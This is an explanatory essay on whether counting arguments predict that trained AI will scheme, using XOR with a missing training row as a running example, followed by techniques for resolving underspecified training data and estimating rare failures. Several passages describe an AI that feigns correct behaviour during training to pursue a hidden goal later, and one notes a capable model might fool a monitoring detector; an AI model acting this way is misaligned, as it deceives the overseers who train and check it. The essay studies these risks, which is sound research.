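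XOR with a missing row shows how the argument's conclusion can be true while its third premise is false. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the unseen quarter of the 15-bit inputs contains 8,192 cases, so 2⁸¹⁹² functions fit the training data. Almost all of these functions get about half of the unseen cases right. All five transformers learned OR instead of XOR, so they got every unseen case wrong. A random choice among the functions that fit would almost never produce this unintended result.

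### Should one count functions, programs or weights?

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the mistake is to count functions rather than the programs that compute them. In his example, a set of points lies on a straight line. Many different programs compute that line, so it should not be treated as a single possibility. Someone who does treat it that way might conclude that memorising the points is more likely than learning the line, because there are many ways to memorise them and do something else in between.

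Suppose programs are strings of L bits, and the shortest program for some function takes K bits. The other L − K bits can contain anything, such as comments that the computer ignores, so roughly 2ᴸ⁻ᴷ of the 2ᴸ strings compute the function, a share of 2⁻ᴷ. If all strings are equally likely, functions with short programs are the most likely, and the count no longer predicts overfitting.

Belrose answered that nothing guarantees that results about such programs carry over to neural networks. Hubinger would also accept counting weight settings but thinks nobody understands them well enough to count them effectively. According to the researcher Alex Turner, an early draft of Belrose and Pope's essay also attributed the overfitting error to counting functions instead of weight settings. Both sides thus reject the count over functions. They disagree about whether any better count makes scheming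 likely, which Belrose and Pope's side regards as an empirical claim that nobody has established. The LessWrong post *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that training is something like a search for programs. If so, Hubinger's count would be more relevant, but the post presents the idea as a hypothesis that still needs a formal statement.

For XOR without (1, 1), we can carry out several of these counts. XOR takes up 0.076 per cent of the weight space of Bland's threshold network, and we calculate that OR takes up about 1.8 per cent if each weight and bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The table compares only the possibilities that fit the three remaining rows:

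| Unit of counting | Share that computes XOR | Share that computes OR |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean functions | 50% | 50% |
| Combinations of logic gates in Bland's network | 10% | 90% |
| Weight settings in Bland's network | 4% | 96% |
| Weight settings of a single threshold unit | 0% | 100% |

Counting settings of the weights instead of functions makes the unintended answer more likely here. If the designer had wanted OR, the same count would have favoured the intended answer by more than 20 to one. Hubinger's correction therefore makes the argument sounder, but the conclusion still depends on how easily the network represents what the designer wants.

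The disagreement between the rows resembles Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle in probability theory that *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies to the debate. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and you choose a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint from the whole disc. The answers differ because "at random" has no definite meaning until you specify how to make the choice.

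A reader objected that friendly goals are rare under almost any way of measuring the possibilities, unless one adds a lot of very specific information. The post's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. We can therefore conclude little from the rarity of friendly goals without knowing how training selects among the possibilities.

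That reply seems right but incomplete. Training data contain a lot of specific information, but that information has to be about the cases that matter. When a row of XOR is missing, the data don't cover that case.

### Guessing without knowing the bias

Carlsmith prefers a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope reply that the same argument could be made about overfitting.

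Carlsmith answered with an example. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about his tastes, you should think it very likely that he ate Chinese food. Then you learn that the week before, Bob played golf when he could have chosen any of a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses or one escape room. Counting the options would have led you to expect a cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this mistake should change your mind much about the restaurant. Likewise, it may have been reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had trained large networks.

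The story about Bob understates the evidence, though. Engineers have trained networks on a great many tasks, and counting the functions that fit the training data would have given the wrong prediction for nearly all the successful ones. If Bob had gone golfing that many times, we should stop predicting his behaviour from the number of venues, although we still wouldn't know which food he likes.

Carlsmith makes this second point too. If networks avoid overfitting because they favour some property, then somebody has to name the property and show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, and a schemer might have a very simple goal. (Carlsmith nevertheless considers the simplicity argument for scheming weak, partly because a schemer has to do extra thinking.)

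A record of good generalisation can also mislead. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, someone who knew only that networks usually generalise well might have wrongly predicted XOR, while someone who knew that transformers tend to learn low-degree functions would have predicted OR.

### Davis on approximating the wrong function

In the LessWrong post *Deep learning is function approximation* (2024), the programmer Zack Davis describes training as a kind of curve fitting. He thinks that words such as "training" and "reward" encourage people to picture a wild animal that may turn on its owner.

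One of Davis's examples is a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. An older method, Q-learning, used a table of the expected score for each action in each game state. A table is useless if the same state almost never occurs twice, so the 2013 researchers replaced it with a network that estimates the score from similar states. Davis finds this account less mysterious than one about growing a digital brain, though no less impressive.

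The description also leads one to look for danger in the choice of function to approximate. Suppose a system learns to predict how each action will affect a bank balance, then searches for the actions with the best predictions. If theft and fraud increase the balance, the system will steal. Its approximation can be perfectly accurate and generalise as expected, because the designer chose the wrong function to approximate. Davis cites a saying among engineers that if a network surprises you, you haven't looked at your training data closely enough.

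The bank example corresponds to an XOR table in which (1, 1) has the wrong label, a mistake that anyone who reads the table can find. If the row is missing instead, a careful reader can still notice that, but cannot tell from the data alone what the network answers for (1, 1).

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, commented on Davis's post that a perfectly trained network is guaranteed to behave well only on the training distribution. He added that a network able to solve difficult problems outside that distribution may well run its own search algorithms, and that nobody knows how to prevent this without severely reducing the network's ability to generalise.

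The essayist Gwern objected to the label "function approximator" because it rules nothing out, just as calling a tiger a set of atoms doesn't rule out that it is dangerous. Gwern also gave a mock proof that AI is harmless: any AI can be encoded as a position in the digits of π, a position is a number, and numbers are harmless.

Gwern is right about the label, but Davis had already conceded that a function approximator could contain an agent and that mathematics does not guarantee safety. Davis claimed that the first danger is more likely to be an agent that people build deliberately, with networks as components, than one hidden inside a network they trained for something else.

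### The exchange over "Deadly by Default"

In 2025 Davis criticised an analogy in Duncan Sabien's essay "Deadly by Default". The essay compares the training data to a teal shape and the AI to a black shape that has to match it. In the analogy, many different black shapes match the teal shape, and most of them look nothing like what the programmers intended.

Davis objected that these shapes are not equally likely. Networks favour simple functions, so training finds roughly the simplest function that fits the data. Anyone who expects misalignment then has to explain why that function would be bad. Davis agreed that superintelligent AI is terrifying but thought the argument from these shapes was a poor reason to believe it. If the AI's shape were unpredictable, it would be hard to explain how companies train useful assistants.

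Sabien accepted that the bias exists and gives some reason for hope, but doubted that it is strong enough to remove the problem. Sabien also argued that we should assume nobody knows how to choose the right data until somebody makes a convincing case that they do. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes the development of superintelligence, pointed out that data contain regularities people do not notice, so the simplest function that fits all of them might look complicated and strange to the network's designers.

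The XOR transformers all learned the same simple function, and it was the wrong one, which supports part of each position. The two sides were closer than their long exchange suggests, since Davis agreed that it matters a great deal whether the simplest fit is misaligned.

Davis then reframed the disagreement as a choice between a "regular" world, where architecture and data determine the outcome in ways scientists can learn, and a "chaotic" one, where small accidents of training determine it. As evidence for a regular world, Davis mentioned experiments in which separately trained networks had interchangeable internal representations. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* also fits this view. Researchers trained 50 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on each of several tasks. Networks trained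 on harder tasks behaved more alike on unfamiliar inputs, even though their weights differed more. The speech models that Ginjala and colleagues trained are evidence for a chaotic world, because their error rates on unfamiliar recordings varied widely between runs.

Even if training were fully regular, the resulting AI could still be unsafe. If every run gives the same wrong answer, engineers can predict the failure and study it in small systems, but they still have to find and correct it. Davis thinks today's language models seem fairly safe because they mostly imitate human text, which people can read. The danger grows as AI systems learn more from rewards and from text that other AI systems produce too quickly for people to check.

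### Byrnes's version of the argument

The researcher Steven Byrnes defended a counting argument that accepts the bias towards simplicity. He regards counting and simplicity as two views of the same thing. Helpfulness is only one of many possible goals, and a program that fills in its goal with whatever bits happen to be there is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Byrnes therefore considers some arbitrary goal more likely than helpfulness, whether one counts goals or compares program lengths.

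Training would normally correct an arbitrary goal, but Byrnes argues that it can't once an AI understands its situation well enough. Whatever such an AI wants, its best strategy is to give the right answers during training and act on its real goal later. Every goal then fits the training data, so the simplest goal that fits is the simplest goal of all, which is very unlikely to be what the designers wanted.

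This argument assumes an AI that can already plan and deceive. Byrnes acknowledges that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story. Byrnes also grants that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if other considerations already rule out this kind of scheming. The CoinRun agents were nowhere near capable of such scheming, so their failures and repairs are little evidence for or against the argument. In a later review, Davis rated Belrose and Pope's essay +9, then lowered the rating to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment.

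We can build a Boolean version by adding a bit t that is +1 in every training example and −1 whenever the network is in use. Suppose the training examples include all four rows of XOR. In use, the network could compute any of the 16 functions of two bits and still fit every example, just as any goal fits the training data in Byrnes's argument. If we count each function as equally likely, the chance that the network computes XOR in use is 1 in 16.

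The min-degree interpolator, however, is x₁x₂, which ignores t and so computes XOR in use as well. The bias toward low degree therefore favours the intended function here, although it leads to the wrong one when a row is missing. Belrose and Pope argue similarly that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

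Byrnes could answer that a schemer's goal never changes. The schemer behaves differently because obedience serves that goal during training and something else serves it afterwards, so one short description might cover both. How short that description is depends on how the model works. Byrnes leaves a blank after "the goal is", and so assumes something like a slot for goals, separate from the machinery that pursues them. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a slot, because it would take resources to keep a system ready for goals it never needs. They think of a goal as a summary of many learned habits. Carlsmith replies that people have explicit goals that explain what they do, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and that an AI could have them too.

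The XOR truth table can't settle this disagreement. Its outputs have no consequences, so planning or deception would serve no purpose for a network that computes them. The example can show that training is not a random draw from the functions that fit, and that the simplest fit may be the wrong one. It can't show how simple helpfulness is for a large model compared with other goals, or whether such a model has goals in Byrnes's sense.

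## How can a designer narrow the gap?

If the row (1, 1) is missing from the training data for XOR, the designer can remove the ambiguity by adding it with the correct output, 0. In larger tasks, designers often don't know which inputs are missing and couldn't label them all if they did. They can still add information about the intended function, such as a symmetry it must have or a person's answers to a few well-chosen questions. They can also test the trained network on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

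### Collecting rare combinations

Suppose each of two independent bits is 1 with probability 0.01. The pair (1, 1) then has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the chance that it is missing from N random examples is

(1 − 0.0001)ᴺ ≈ e^(−N/10,000).

The chance of never seeing the pair in N random examples falls to 5 per cent when N is 10,000 × ln 20, or about 30,000. If three such bits must all be 1, it takes about three million examples.

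If the designer instead draws each bit as 1 with probability ½, 11 examples are enough for (1, 1). A little deliberate sampling can also work in larger systems. The CoinRun agent failed much less often when 2 per cent of its training levels had a randomly placed coin.

Nobody can check every long input. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs of 100 bits, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 40 trillion years. Covering every combination of values for a few bits takes far fewer inputs. Fifty uniformly random inputs have about a 99 per cent chance of including all four settings of every pair of bits, and 43,000 have about the same chance of including every setting of every ten bits. If a network goes wrong whenever some ten bits have particular values, it will almost certainly fail on at least one of these 43,000. If 1s were instead as rare as in the first example, the chance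 that ten particular bits of an input were all 1 would be 10⁻²⁰.

This doesn't help if the intended function, like parity, depends on all 100 bits in a way that smaller combinations don't reveal. Somebody also has to supply the correct outputs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes concentrating an agent's training on levels where its reward falls furthest short of the best possible, so the designer doesn't have to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn. But this requires levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and a reward that is correct in those levels. The paper notes that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases.

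### Restricting the possible functions

A designer who knows that the intended function is the parity of some subset of two bits has only four functions to choose from:

| Bits that count | Function | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| second | x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two examples (0, 1) → 1 and (1, 0) → 1 leave only XOR, so they determine the answer for (1, 1). The row (0, 0) would not help, because all four functions output 0 there.

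Suppose the designer is wrong about the class and the intended function is OR. XOR is still the only function in the table that fits the same two examples, so the data don't reveal the mistake. Adding (1, 1) → 1 would reveal it, because no function in the table fits all three examples. Testing a restriction therefore takes more examples than choosing a function within it.

A restriction can also be correct but useless. XOR gives the same answer when its inputs are swapped, but so does OR, so requiring this symmetry doesn't determine the missing row. Requiring that the output never fall when an input changes from 0 to 1 would determine it, giving OR's answer.

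Symmetry is more useful in the example of three voters, where voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. If the function treats all voters alike, its answer for (−1, −1, +1) must be the same as for (−1, +1, −1), which is in the training data. Swapping voters leaves (−1, −1, −1) unchanged, so that symmetry doesn't help there. But reversing every vote should reverse the majority, so the answer must be the opposite of the answer for (+1, +1, +1).

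Abbe and colleagues turned symmetry into a regulariser, an extra term in the loss:

average of (g(x) − g(π(x)))²,

where g is the network's output, x a random input and π a random reordering of its bits. The term needs no labels, so it can use inputs from the unseen region. They tried it on their task with 15 products of neighbouring bits around a circle. Without the regulariser, the transformer lost the product of the three bits that were never all −1 in training, and its average error was 8.14. With it, the transformer recovered most of the product, and the error fell to 0.95 over ten random seeds.

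The regulariser worked even though it assumes too much symmetry. Rotations leave the target unchanged, but most other reorderings change it. On uniform inputs, we calculate an average penalty of about 29 for the intended function and 38 for the min-degree interpolator, but a mixture of the two with about 15 per cent of the interpolator has a slightly lower penalty than either. A regulariser that used only rotations would give the intended function a penalty of zero, but the designer would have to know that rotation is the right symmetry. The attention mask for XOR and the sensitivity penalty for noisy inputs required similar knowledge.

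Experts can sometimes provide information that the training examples lack. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted whether patients would survive for ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. They used a survey of five clinicians to help identify nine features, including cancer stage, for which a higher value should never raise the predicted chance of survival if everything else stays the same. They then trained boosted decision trees, which are not neural networks, with and without these restrictions.

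The unrestricted model's predictions still broke the rules in places, even after training on 68,345 patients. It and the restricted model both scored 0.77 on a standard measure of how well they ranked patients by risk, so the test scores were no basis for choosing between them. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the restrictions improved the scores. When Vallon and colleagues imposed restrictions that contradicted clinical experience, performance fell. They could detect this drop only because the test data covered the cases that the wrong restrictions affected.

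### Asking about disagreements

Separately trained networks can share a bias and so agree with one another, as Ma and colleagues' five transformers did. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train models to disagree. Their network has several output layers, or heads, on top of shared hidden layers. Every head must fit the labelled training data. On a separate set of unlabelled inputs, the loss also penalises mutual information, which measures how much one head's predictions reveal about another's. (Rewarding opposite answers would not be enough, because a head that always contradicted another could rely on the same features.)

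A person then labels the inputs on which the heads differ most, and the designer keeps the head that gets the most right.

For XOR without (1, 1), suppose that the unlabelled set contains all four inputs equally often. Two heads that fit the three known rows have these possibilities:

| Functions computed by the two heads | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| OR and OR | 0.81 bits |
| XOR and XOR | 1 bit |
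| OR and XOR | 0.31 bits |

The penalty is lowest when one head computes OR and the other XOR. They disagree only on (1, 1), so the person only has to label that input, and the label 0 selects XOR. If (1, 1) is missing from the unlabelled inputs too, all three pairs have the same mutual information, so the penalty doesn't push the heads to differ.

With four rows, this is a roundabout way to ask an obvious question. It becomes useful when there are too many unlabelled inputs for a person to look through. In one experiment, every waterbird in the labelled training images appeared against water and every landbird against land, so a classifier could rely on either the bird or the background. The table gives the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background each method handled worst:

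| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The better of two such networks, chosen using labels | 36.0% |
| Two heads trained to disagree, one chosen using labels | 82.4% |

Labels alone helped little when both candidates had learned much the same thing. Lee and colleagues' method, using four labelled images from outside the training distribution, did better than two methods that trained further on 128 such images. It did less well on a benchmark of celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent. An earlier method reached 81.1 per cent there, but fell to 40.6 per cent when its designers could not use group labels to tune it.

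The number of heads also limits what the person's answers can achieve. If 20 rows are missing and any completion is possible, about a million functions fit the data, and a person has to label all 20 rows to identify the right one. Two heads compute only two of these functions, so a single label is enough only if inductive bias has already led one of the heads to the intended function.

Choosing questions on which models disagree goes back to query-by-committee methods from the early 1990s. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) looks for the smallest change to the observed conditions that would make two models disagree when both fit the data equally well. If a very small change is enough, a designer has little reason to trust either model outside the observed conditions.

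Demonstrations can be similarly ambiguous for a robot that learns from them. Someone who often moves a cup near a laptop may not care about the distance between them, or may have had no occasion to show a preference. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies features whose importance is unclear in this way, tells the person "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot instead generates its own questions about preferences, so the person doesn't have to think of informative demonstrations.

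Agreement does not prove that the data or instructions were clear. In the coding experiments from *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, vague task descriptions made the programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average, but many vague tasks produced no disagreement.

### Why held-out tests miss the problem

Held-out test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. If that distribution never produces (1, 1), XOR and OR get the same score however many examples the test contains.

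If the missing case is rare rather than absent, a large enough test will include it. If a network makes no errors on N independent test examples, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on the distribution they came from is at most about 3/N. For 30,000 examples this is 1 in 10,000, which is the frequency of (1, 1) when each bit is 1 with probability 0.01. A network that computes OR therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors on the test.

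Testing on a different distribution can expose the error much sooner. Vallon and colleagues describe three common kinds of stress test: checking subgroups separately, changing the test distribution, and making a specific change to an input to see whether the output responds correctly. For XOR, the last kind could compare (0, 1) with (1, 1). A network that computes OR gives the same answer to both, which is wrong because flipping one bit should always change XOR. The tester needs no label for either input, but has to know this rule and think to make the comparison.

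### Checking every case

On a small Boolean domain, a designer can check the whole truth table. Twenty bits give about a million rows, which a computer can run through quickly if another program supplies the correct answers. (If such a program exists, of course, the network may be unnecessary.)

When a network's inputs are real numbers, a designer can sometimes check whole regions of inputs at once. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment research group, did this for a ten-parameter network that finds the smaller of two numbers. The network's output is linear within each of six regions. ARC's *AlgZoo* explains that the network is always right in four of them and makes mistakes in the other two only when the numbers are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of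 examples for similar precision.

The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the method soon becomes impractical. ARC also studied a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Its researchers identified what several hidden units compute, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

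### Estimating rare failures without sampling

ARC's larger aim is to estimate how often a trained network will fail, even when failures are too rare to find by trying random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. But about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, which can then be multiplied.

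The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An estimator therefore needs a correct account of the network's structure. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly its list of parameters, that would let an algorithm match the accuracy of sampling without using more computation. The explanation might make no sense to a person.

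The best results so far concern networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the distribution of inputs and approximate how each layer transforms it. They track averages, correlations between pairs of units and similar relations among larger groups. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes over 100 times as efficient as sampling. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, they estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30 per cent. That many samples would usually have included no such cases. With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

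Wu and colleagues also used such estimates for training. In principle, this could teach a network to avoid a dangerous event that never appears in its training samples. So far they have only tested the method by training one small network to imitate another, and ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

Training adds another difficulty, because it can make particular relations among many units important, and the method would have to find which ones to track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the work on random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. The remaining step is to follow the network through training, which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC described even the first step as incomplete when it announced a public competition for such methods. In August 2026 its executive director wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the group had about a 10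 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI made its work obsolete.

Less ambitious methods exist for trained language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two on small transformers. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. The other extrapolates from the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both beat random sampling, and the search did better. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the search often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero. An extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, which may be acceptable if missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm.

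All these methods need a definition of failure and a distribution of inputs, which the estimator doesn't provide. ARC imagines a detector, built from language models, that inspects each output, but acknowledges that a more capable model might learn to fool it. Even for XOR, the detector would need to contain the correct answer for (1, 1).
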